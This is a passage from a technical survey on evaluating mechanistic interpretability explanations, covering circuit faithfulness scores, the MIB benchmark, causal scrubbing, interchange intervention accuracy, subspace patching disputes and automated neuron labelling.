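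Wang and colleagues averaged first, but when Miller and colleagues divided first, the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher. The middle half of the scores for single prompts also covered a range of up to 50%, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by a very small number can produce such outliers. If the full network's logit difference is only 0.01 in favor of "Mary" and the circuit's is 2, the score for that prompt is 20,000%.

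This spread is a more serious problem for the explanation than the choice of formula, because the good average may come from errors that cancel out. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, and ask researchers to report the worst case along with the average.

### The ablation as part of the question

Miller and colleagues conclude from these results that a circuit is only right or wrong relative to an ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. If a researcher wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, the replacement value should be zero, which removes that decision from the rest of the network. If the researcher takes it as given that a name comes next and asks how the model picks the correct one, the replacement value should be the mean. In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program,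 Miller and colleagues also found that the correct circuit depends on the ablation.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same point about the other input in a resampling test. If that input replaces one of the names with a random name, the circuit's task is to rank the correct name above a random one rather than to produce the correct name.

This is a good reply about the choice of replacement value. Researchers should therefore state which question they are asking and choose an ablation that fits it, but then scores from studies that used different ablations can't be compared, because the studies asked different questions. The reply also doesn't cover everything that changed the score. Researchers are asking the same question whether they average seven sentences or a hundred to get a mean, and whether they divide before or after averaging. When a score depends heavily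 on details like these, the measurement is unreliable. Miller and colleagues also hold that some choices have a correct answer, so that the test should ablate edges if the explanation names edges, and distinguish token positions if it names those.

### Statistical tests on six published circuits

A score of 87% also doesn't indicate how good that result is. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced scores with statistical tests that a circuit either passes or fails. Three of their tests are criteria for an ideal circuit.

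The equivalence test measures the share of inputs on which the circuit scores higher than the full network. If the two are equally good, this should be about half, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The independence test runs the network without the circuit and checks whether its score still varies with the full network's score across inputs. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the two scores should be unrelated.

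The minimality test compares each edge of the circuit with edges that are probably irrelevant. The team got these edges by adding a random path to the circuit. They then removed one of the new edges, recorded how much the score changed, and repeated the whole process 1,000 to 10,000 times. A circuit fails if removing at least one of its own edges has no more effect than removing these random additions.

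They tested two circuits in compiled transformers, whose mechanism is known, and four that researchers had found in trained models. The four include the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". The docstring circuit handles Python documentation. The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, makes the model predict that a war that began in 1973 ended in a later year.

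| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test. The IOI circuit came closest, beating the full model on 24% of inputs, followed by the docstring (10%), greater-than (7%) and induction (3%) circuits. The IOI result seems to contradict that of Miller and colleagues, whose median of over 100% means that the circuit usually beats the model. Both teams ablated edges, but Miller and colleagues followed the circuit's token positions for that result and Shi and colleagues apparently did not, which may explain the difference.

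The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the full network and ignores by how much. The circuit in the averaging example would look perfect because it wins once and loses once, even though it is wrong by 1 on both prompts. A circuit that was always slightly worse than the network would fail. For equivalence and independence, a pass means only that the test did not detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss one. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 sequences.

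The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is also doubtful. An appendix to the same study reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges mattered significantly more than the random additions. The minimality test also removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, with no equivalent of Wang and colleagues' set K, so an edge can fail because its backup is still in place. This may partly explain why the IOI circuit fails.

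Still, the failures indicate that the circuits contain unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's without making either less faithful.

Two more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits 30% of its size. In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring circuit did not do clearly more damage than removing a random one.

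Surprisingly, in Shi and colleagues' necessity tests, ablating all of GPT-2 small by resampling hurt performance on the IOI and greater-than tasks less than ablating only the circuit. This did not happen when they ablated with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by, particularly with resampling.

### Scores across circuit sizes

A faithfulness score also depends on how large the researcher lets the circuit grow, since the full network is always perfectly faithful to itself. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, which Mueller and colleagues introduced, deals with this by scoring a method for finding circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. It covers four language models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science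 questions. Faithfulness is a normalised score whose baseline is the network with everything ablated, written ∅:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to an altered prompt. Two summaries combine the sizes, with k the share of edges in the circuit:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit departs from the full network in either direction, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into these two measures because researchers had been using the term for both aims. They recommend CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour, so it is the relevant measure for grading explanations.

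Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7, because they recover almost nothing until they include around half the network. The best method in the original comparison uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, which takes much less compute than ablating them all. Its CMD was 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 for IOI in Llama, but 0.22 for the harder science questions in Llama. The exact method, which ablates every edge in turn, scored 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, which may explain some of this. They add that the effect of ablating one edge at a time poorly predicts the effect of ablating many at once.

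*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the first public competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. One team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. It equalled or slightly beat the best earlier CMD on four of the nine combinations of model and task it entered, with 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small. It was slightly worse on four others and much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method. For Llama, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a modified gradient method had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. There is now little room for improvement on the easier tasks.

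CPR has no such ceiling. Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), which learns a ranking of components by gradient descent, currently has the highest score. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that behaved exactly like the network at every size would score 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the correct answer more than five times as strongly as the network does. The team trained MAttr to do this, and it could be useful for finding components that help with a task, but the resulting circuits are not an accurate description of the network.

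Arora and colleagues themselves name two flaws in CPR. Large overshoots at some circuit sizes can offset failures at others, and the score hardly depends on small circuits, the ones a person might understand. Because the integral runs over k on a linear scale, circuits with more than half the edges get half the weight, while those with up to 1% of the edges get about a hundredth. CMD shares the second flaw.

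The choice between the two summaries can decide which method wins. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's released circuits with those of their own method on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly from overshoot. On CMD, where lower is better, their own method averaged about 0.24 and MAttr about 0.92. MAttr's score is worse than that of Mueller and colleagues' random circuits, though the comparison is loose because those circuits consisted of random edges. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also devised a third summary, which caps scores at 1 and gives small circuits more weight. MAttr came out ahead on this one too, because its circuits recover the behaviour at smaller sizes.

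A grader should also check that two good scores belong to the same circuits. For any one set of circuits, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. For IOI in the model Gemma 2, the gradient method from the original comparison has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. That CPR would require a CMD of at least 2.20, so the two scores must come from different selections of edges.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

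MIB measures what a circuit can do alone, so it doesn't test whether the network depends on that circuit. Several recent studies test this by ablating the circuit itself. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats completeness as necessity and measures it by the accuracy of the remaining network, which should be close to zero. This is Wang and colleagues' criterion with K set to the whole circuit. It needs no search over subsets, but it can miss problems that a search might find in the other subsets.

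The two kinds of test often disagree. *Sparse Transformer* reports on 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, in a model trained to be easy to interpret. On average, the circuits alone gave the right word a slightly higher probability than the full model did, and 14 of the 16 reached at least 95% of the full model's probability. Ablating the circuit cut the full model's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the model retained much of its probability for the right word without that circuit, which suggests that other pathways do the same job.

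Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar split between methods when they compared MAttr with their own method on 15 combinations of model and task, using attention heads only. MAttr's circuits were more faithful in eight combinations, but removing their own method's circuits did more damage than removing MAttr's in twelve. They attribute this to training, since MAttr learns by ablating everything outside the circuit and their method learns by ablating the circuit itself.

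Removing a circuit can also hurt a task by breaking something that many tasks share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average harm that the removal does to the model's other tasks. Several methods that had looked competitive then scored below zero on at least one task, because removing the circuit for that task hurt the other tasks more, on average, than the one it was meant to explain.

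## Swapping activations the explanation treats as equal: causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

Swapping tests check what a circuit's parts compute, which removal tests don't. Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that shouldn't hurt the model's performance if the explanation is right. Interchange interventions also make swaps that should change the model's answer in a way the researcher can predict.

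### How causal scrubbing states a hypothesis

A team at a nonprofit AI safety laboratory introduced the method in 2022, in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. A researcher who wants to use it has to write the hypothesis in three parts:

- the network's computational graph, G, extended so that its output is the behaviour to be explained, usually the loss
- a smaller interpretation graph, I, whose nodes compute things a person can understand
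- a correspondence, which matches every node and edge of I to a node and edge of G.

The researcher may redraw G, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as the new graph gives the same output as the original on every input in the dataset. Any node of G with no corresponding node in I counts as unimportant.

The correspondence specifies which nodes match but not how an activation encodes a value. Causal scrubbing therefore tests the fairly weak claim that inputs with the same value in I have interchangeable activations in G. It can't distinguish "this node detects numbers above 3" from "this node detects numbers of 3 or less", because both permit the same swaps.

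The team's small example has inputs made of three numbers and a true-or-false label. Nodes A, B and C read the numbers and feed node D. The graph then compares D's output with the label to get a loss. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number are unimportant.

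### The algorithm on the small example

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the inputs. At each node it finds all the inputs that, according to the hypothesis, would give the node an equivalent activation, picks one at random, and repeats the procedure for the nodes that feed into this one. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The replacements below are invented.

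| Value to replace | What the new input must share | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (2, 8, 1) |
| A | The first number is 3 or less, as in (2, 8, 1) | (0, 5, 6) |
| B | The second number is above 3, as in (2, 8, 1) | (7, 4, 9) |
| C | Nothing | (9, 1, 3) |
| Second and third numbers going into A | Nothing | (6, 2, 8) |
| First and third numbers going into B | Nothing | (1, 7, 5) |

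The network now computes A from (0, 2, 8), B from (1, 4, 5) and C from (9, 1, 3). D combines the three results, and the algorithm scores D's output against the label "true", which is all that remains of the reference input. A's answer has changed from yes to no, but the hypothesis allows this because D's answer is still yes.

After repeating this for many reference inputs, the researcher compares the average loss with the original network's. If the hypothesis is right, the two losses should be about equal. If D actually required both numbers to be above 3, the swap in the table would change its answer to "false", and the loss would rise.

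The algorithm takes a lot of computation because it visits each node once for every path from that node to the output. In the worst case, the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph.

### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing always replaces an activation with one from another input, never with zero or a mean. Redwood Research argues that this follows from the claim under test. A researcher who calls a component unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information about the particular input, not that the network would run equally well without it. Substituting the component's value from a random other input removes that information while keeping the component's usual range of values.

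The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three arguments against the alternatives. One is that the component may never take the value zero or its mean value. If its activations form two separate clusters, for instance, the mean lies between them, and training did not determine how the rest of the network would respond to it.

That response can also distort the score in either direction. For example, a network that estimates a quantity might happen to give higher estimates when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Ablating the component this way would worsen performance on data where the network already guesses too high, making the component look important, but would improve performance on data where the guesses are too low.

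The third argument is that setting a module to zero can hide its role by triggering a backup. Suppose training sometimes switched the module off, and the network learned to use another one whenever that happened. Zeroing the module then hardly hurts performance, so the module appears to do nothing. Replacing its output with a value from another input doesn't trigger the backup, so performance drops.

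Resampling can bias the result too, because a replacement activation can add misleading information as well as remove the true information. In the sports circuit that Miller and colleagues tested, values from other prompts pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Causal scrubbing reduces this effect by drawing from the whole dataset, which includes inputs with the same answer, but doesn't eliminate it.

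### Results on a parenthesis checker

The team first tried the method on a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. Earlier work had suggested that two "counting" heads check that there are as many opening as closing parentheses, and that a "depth" head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The network's loss was 0.0003. Shuffling its answers among the inputs raised the loss to 4.30, which the team counted as 0% recovered.

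| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The counting heads compare the totals and the depth head checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the first parenthesis is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, and the counting heads get their information from a particular first-layer head | 0.55 | 88% |
| As the second row, and the depth head gets a separate result from each position | 0.97 | 77% |
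| As above, with a better account of what the first-layer head computes | 0.68 | 84% |
| The third and fifth rows combined, with a small refinement | 1.22 | 72% |

The score tends to fall as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because more detail permits more swaps. The full version combines up to 51 different inputs in a single run, 42 of which feed the depth head. That head responds to a sign of imbalance at any position, so one slightly unsuitable replacement can flip the network's answer.

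The team knew the counting heads were doing something extra because they had plotted the heads' outputs. They could not have learned this from the 88% in the first row. Strings that start with a closing parenthesis are always unbalanced, and the original feature agreed with the corrected one on most inputs, so using the original lowered the score only slightly.

The 72% also looks better than it is, because a constant guess would have a lower loss than the scrubbed network. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that always gave 26% as the probability of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22. With this program as the baseline, the percentage recovered would be below −100%. The scrubbed network is still not useless, since much of its loss comes from being confidently wrong.

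### Results on induction heads

The second trial studied induction heads in a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Its tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". In the standard account of how the model continues a repeated sequence, a first-layer head records at "ley" that the previous token was "urs". When "urs" appears again, an induction head in the second layer uses that record to attend to "ley" and copies it to the output.

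*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* splits this account into three claims about an induction head's inputs: the query comes only from the current token, the key only from the previous-token head, and the value only from the token the head copies. On tokens after which induction tends to help, running the two induction heads on an unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of that 0.053 increase, with each claim tested separately and then all three together.

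| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, but only through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads run without any swaps in the queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
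| 4. As 2, but for the queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, but the previous-token head has two attention patterns, typical and atypical | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint score is close to the product of the three separate scores. An explanation can therefore score fairly well on each part and still do badly as a whole. A grader who saw only the separate test results for the standard account would not expect its joint score to be 35%.

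The third refinement has the highest score, 91%, partly because it makes no claim about four heads and so has less to get wrong. The team still preferred the fourth and fifth. The fourth has to explain why three of those heads can attend to tokens throughout the text. These heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer every copy contributes the same thing, so the result is much the same as if the heads had attended only to the current token.

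This was a toy model even by the standards of 2022, so these figures are weak evidence about how induction works in larger models. They do show that a widely repeated account can miss most of an effect and still be right about the general idea.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can reject many wrong hypotheses. Researchers have tried it on small artificial graphs whose mechanism they had written themselves. One graph added four digits from left to right, and each of 24 hypotheses gave a different order for adding them. The correct order had a loss of zero, and so did the order with the first two digits exchanged, which describes the same sum. The other orders had higher losses, which rose with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong. Shuffled answers had a loss of 68.2.

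Other wrong hypotheses passed for several reasons, one of which is that a hypothesis can be too vague to fail. For example, a hypothesis can treat the entire parenthesis checker as one node that "computes whether the string is balanced". It then permits swaps only between the outputs for strings with the same label. Those swaps can't change the average loss, so the hypothesis scores 100% however the network works.

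Even with a more detailed hypothesis, causal scrubbing doesn't test how each node computes its output. One artificial graph took two numbers, x and y, and checked whether 1/x was less than 1/y. The hypothesis that it checked whether x was greater than y got a perfect score, because the two calculations always agree for positive numbers. Likewise, the hypothesis "this part sorts the list" passes whichever sorting method the network uses. If the researcher claims a particular method and gives its steps separate nodes, scrubbing can detect that the network uses a different one.

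The dataset also limits the test. When two features always occur together in the data, either label permits the same swaps. If only one text in the dataset has the property that a replacement must share, no other text can replace it. The basic algorithm also requires exact equality, so it can't swap activations between inputs whose values of a continuous quantity are only nearly equal.

The most worrying failures come from errors that cancel in the average. Suppose the inputs are two bits, and the correct answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing then keeps the second bit and randomises the first.

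| Input | Correct answer | Network's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both columns of errors average 0.5, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it specifies the wrong bit. This network does no better than guessing, but the same thing can happen with a network that does better. Another artificial graph added several digits and a final number, either 1 or −1, and then wrongly added 2, so its error was always 2. The hypothesis was that the final number was irrelevant. Swapping that number gave an error of 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. The average error was still 2, compared with 6 for random answers.

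Redwood Research describes a more realistic case. A network may have components that suppress a rule of thumb on inputs where it doesn't apply, but only hurt performance on inputs where it does. An explanation that leaves out these components overestimates how much the rule contributes, and this overestimate can hide other omissions.

### Input-by-input comparison and worst-case swaps

The simplest way to keep errors from cancelling is to compare the network's error with its scrubbed version's error on each input before averaging. In the two-bit example, the error changes by 0.5 on every input, so the hypothesis fails. Comparing outputs instead of errors would be stricter, because two different wrong answers can have the same error.

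The team used averages so that an explanation wouldn't have to account for noise. For example, when a neuron represents two features, each sometimes interferes with the other. If the explanation doesn't cover this interference, causal scrubbing moves it from the inputs where it occurs to random other inputs. The average loss stays about the same, but a comparison of individual inputs would count the interference against the explanation. A large discrepancy on individual inputs therefore doesn't always refute the explanation, but it is a reason to look for the cause.

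The other remedy is to look for the most damaging swaps the hypothesis permits instead of choosing at random. An adversary might add detail to the hypothesis, which rules out some swaps, and keep whichever addition changes the result most. Or it might pick the worst replacement for each activation, which in the two-bit example would make the network wrong every time.

The parenthesis checker shows why this is useful. When the team split the depth head's input at each position into several terms and drew each from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%, even though the hypothesis had become more specific and should have been harder to pass. The score rose because mixing terms from different strings had hidden signs of imbalance that the hypothesis left out. The team rejected the improvement because the new hypothesis also allowed drawing all the terms from one string, and an adversary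 who did so would bring the score back to 77%.

Worst-case scores are less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is, since one bad swap can give an otherwise good explanation a bad score. They also don't help with a hypothesis that is too vague, because every swap it permits is harmless.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, came to regret presenting it as a test of hypotheses, and prefers to see it as a way of deriving a strong prediction from a hypothesis, namely that the average output will stay the same if someone makes all the permitted swaps at once. A failed prediction is a problem for the hypothesis, but a good score seems best read as one successful prediction that leaves many others untested, including those about smaller sets of swaps. Shlegeris suggested checking the worst of these too.

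Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, one of its authors said they didn't know whether such scores meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with small gaps, and proposed checking whether it helps with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. The team gave up interpretability research within months, partly because of these results, and Shlegeris doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of non-toy networks. Results for simple networks have been more encouraging; another commenter reported that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic held up quite well under scrubbing.

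### Interchange intervention accuracy and causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing compares the network only with itself, so it doesn't test whether a swap that should change the answer changes it to the right one. Interchange interventions test this by running the proposed algorithm alongside the network.

Suppose a network receives four objects, in two pairs, and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm first computes L, whether the left pair match, and then compares L with whether the right pair match. For the base input (red, red, blue, green), L is true and the right pair differ, so the answer is "no". The source input has a left pair that differ, so its L is false. If the algorithm runs on the base input with L set to false, its answer becomes "yes", because the algorithm now treats both pairs as mismatched. The researcher takes the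 activation that supposedly holds L from the network's run on the source input and inserts it into the run on the base input. If the explanation is right, the network's answer should also become "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (number of swaps after which both give the same answer) / (number of swaps tried)

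*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes an IIA of 100% as showing that the algorithm is a faithful explanation under the interventions performed. Other inputs or swaps might give a different result. Scores of 100% are rare. In earlier work on how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, members of the same group got around 85%, even on inputs unlike those they had used to find the mapping.

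Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how close an algorithm comes to being a causal abstraction of the network. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect.

In the strictest version, each variable has its own set of neurons, and no two sets overlap. But networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations first. Let φ be a reversible function that turns a layer's activations h into an equally long list of new coordinates. A swap then takes three steps:

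1. Compute φ(h) for the base input and for the source input.
2. In the base input's list, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the list back into activations, and let the network continue.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a researcher who chooses mappings by hand may test the wrong ones and miss structure that is there. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead finds the mapping φ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, φ can only rotate or reflect the activation space, which amounts to assuming that the network encodes each variable along a set of straight directions.

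### Mappings flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be so simple, and some features do seem to have curved or otherwise non-linear representations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on φ, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, for swaps of the kind IIA uses. They assume that:

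- the possible inputs can be counted, as texts can
- every layer's activations are different for every input, so that no information about the input is lost
- at every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task.

Such a mapping exists because, under the assumptions, a layer's activations identify the input. A flexible enough φ can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable would have on that input and store it in a few coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can compute the algorithm's answer from the new combination of coordinates and map that combination to an activation that makes the network give this answer, so the mapping runs the algorithm and the network only has to read out the result.

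Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in experiments. They trained a small network on the matching task. With a linear φ, the IIA for L fell substantially by the third layer, which had looked like evidence about where the network stores the variable. When φ was a neural network, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, and it was over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

The IOI experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one variable, the order of the names. Flexible mappings reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. They did almost as well on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ had near-perfect IIA throughout training. A linear φ approached that level only late in training,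 roughly as the model's own performance improved.

A score that is perfect for a network with random weights can't be evidence of how a trained network works. So the objection holds for IIA with an unrestricted mapping, but it is weaker against IIA in general. One algorithm for the matching task, which copied the first object, stayed at around 50% IIA with every mapping. The team's further experiments suggest that φ was too small, so fitting an arbitrary algorithm isn't always easy in practice. The proof also shows only that a mapping exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. On the IOI task, the flexible mapping had low IIA when the test sentences used different names from those in training, a failure that didn't show up on new sentences with familiar names.

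A grader can therefore ask for a test on new names or objects, and for the IIA of the same kind of mapping on an untrained copy of the network. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear φ if there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise a trade-off between the mapping's accuracy and its complexity, though they know of no principled way to set that trade-off. Researchers argued over the same trade-off for probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it.

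Causal scrubbing is open to a version of the same objection, even though it doesn't learn a mapping. Researchers can rewrite the network's graph in any way that preserves its outputs on the dataset. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that this permits trivial rewrites, including replacing the whole computation with a lookup table. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that an interpretation is mechanistic.

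### The dispute over subspace patching

Even a linear mapping may find a variable that the network doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied swaps along a single direction in a component's activation space. If v is a direction of length 1, then patching from input A into input B gives

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where a and b are the component's activations on the two inputs. For this to change the output, the activations have to differ along v, and movement along v has to affect later parts of the network. One would expect both to be true of a direction that carries the variable. But v can also be the sum of two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that it differs between inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but stays the same on all normal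 inputs.

In one example, a network copies a number x through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit is therefore disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit's value, even though it left that unit unchanged.

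Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads send the position of the repeated name to the Name Mover Heads. An MLP layer lies between these two sets of heads, and Wang and colleagues had not found that it contributed much. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction that seemed to carry the position, both in this MLP and in the residual stream.

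| Patched from a sentence with the names in the other order | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Patching the direction in the MLP removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but most of this effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part is taken out. Replacing the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch opened a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They accept the direction in the residual stream as genuine because further experiments on the mechanism supported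 it.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in ways that later parts of the network ignore, so a good direction can have a disconnected part too. To show this, they apply the same check to the third unit of the copying network, which both sides regard as responsible for the copying. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation, patching from 5 into 1 along this gives only 1.8. The check would therefore reject a direction that both sides accept.

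That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a direction of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch gives the full 5. Rescaling therefore makes the third unit look less illusory, not more, as Wu and colleagues write it would. But the check still doesn't separate the two directions, because the supposedly illusory one also gives 5 once its disconnected part is removed. Only one direction in this network affects the output, and both patches end up using it, so the copying network can't show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this case, since rotating the hidden units would exchange the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components.

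Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is too small. The patches in the MLP flipped at most 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They reply that several components send the same signal in IOI, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer alone, and three with an effect of this size would be enough to flip it.

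By IIA, Wu and colleagues are right that the MLP direction fails, and nobody should have accepted it as the model's position variable. But researchers often judge patches by logit difference, and a 46.7% fall would persuade many of them to accept it. The result for the whole layer is the best evidence that they would be mistaken, and getting it takes only one more patch.

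## Testing predictions on held-out inputs

Researchers usually adjust an explanation until it fits the inputs they are studying, so a good fit to those inputs is weak evidence. A better test is to predict what the network does on held-out inputs.

The errors this test can reveal depend on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Suppose a neuron responds to dates in a set of history articles, and a researcher labels it "years". More history articles might show that the neuron doesn't respond to years before 1900, which didn't appear in the first set. They probably wouldn't show that it responds to every four-digit number, because nearly all four-digit numbers in history articles are years. To test for that, the researcher needs a different kind of input, such as price lists.

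A label that predicts the neuron's activations on every text might still be wrong about what the neuron does, because the rest of the model might not use the neuron's output. The hardest test is to predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried. If the rest of the model gets the year a text is about from this neuron, then copying the neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

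### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the easiest of these tests. They had GPT-4 write and score labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads some texts together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 gets only the label and some other texts, and predicts the activation on each token. This is the simulation.
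3. The score is the correlation between the simulated and the real activations.

Written out, with aᵢ as the real activation on token i, sᵢ as the simulated one, and ā and s̄ as their averages, the score is

score = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²]

The score is 1 if the simulated and real activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Halving every simulated activation doesn't change the score, so it measures whether the label predicts where the neuron is most active, not how active it is.

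According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, the team labelled all 307,200 neurons, and more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. A low score is hard to interpret because the label could be bad, the simulator could have misapplied a good label, or the neuron might have no short description.

OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation. The label also leaves out the neuron's effects. A neuron that is active on full stops could be causing the model to capitalize the next word, or it could be counting sentences.

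### Texts chosen to expose a bad label

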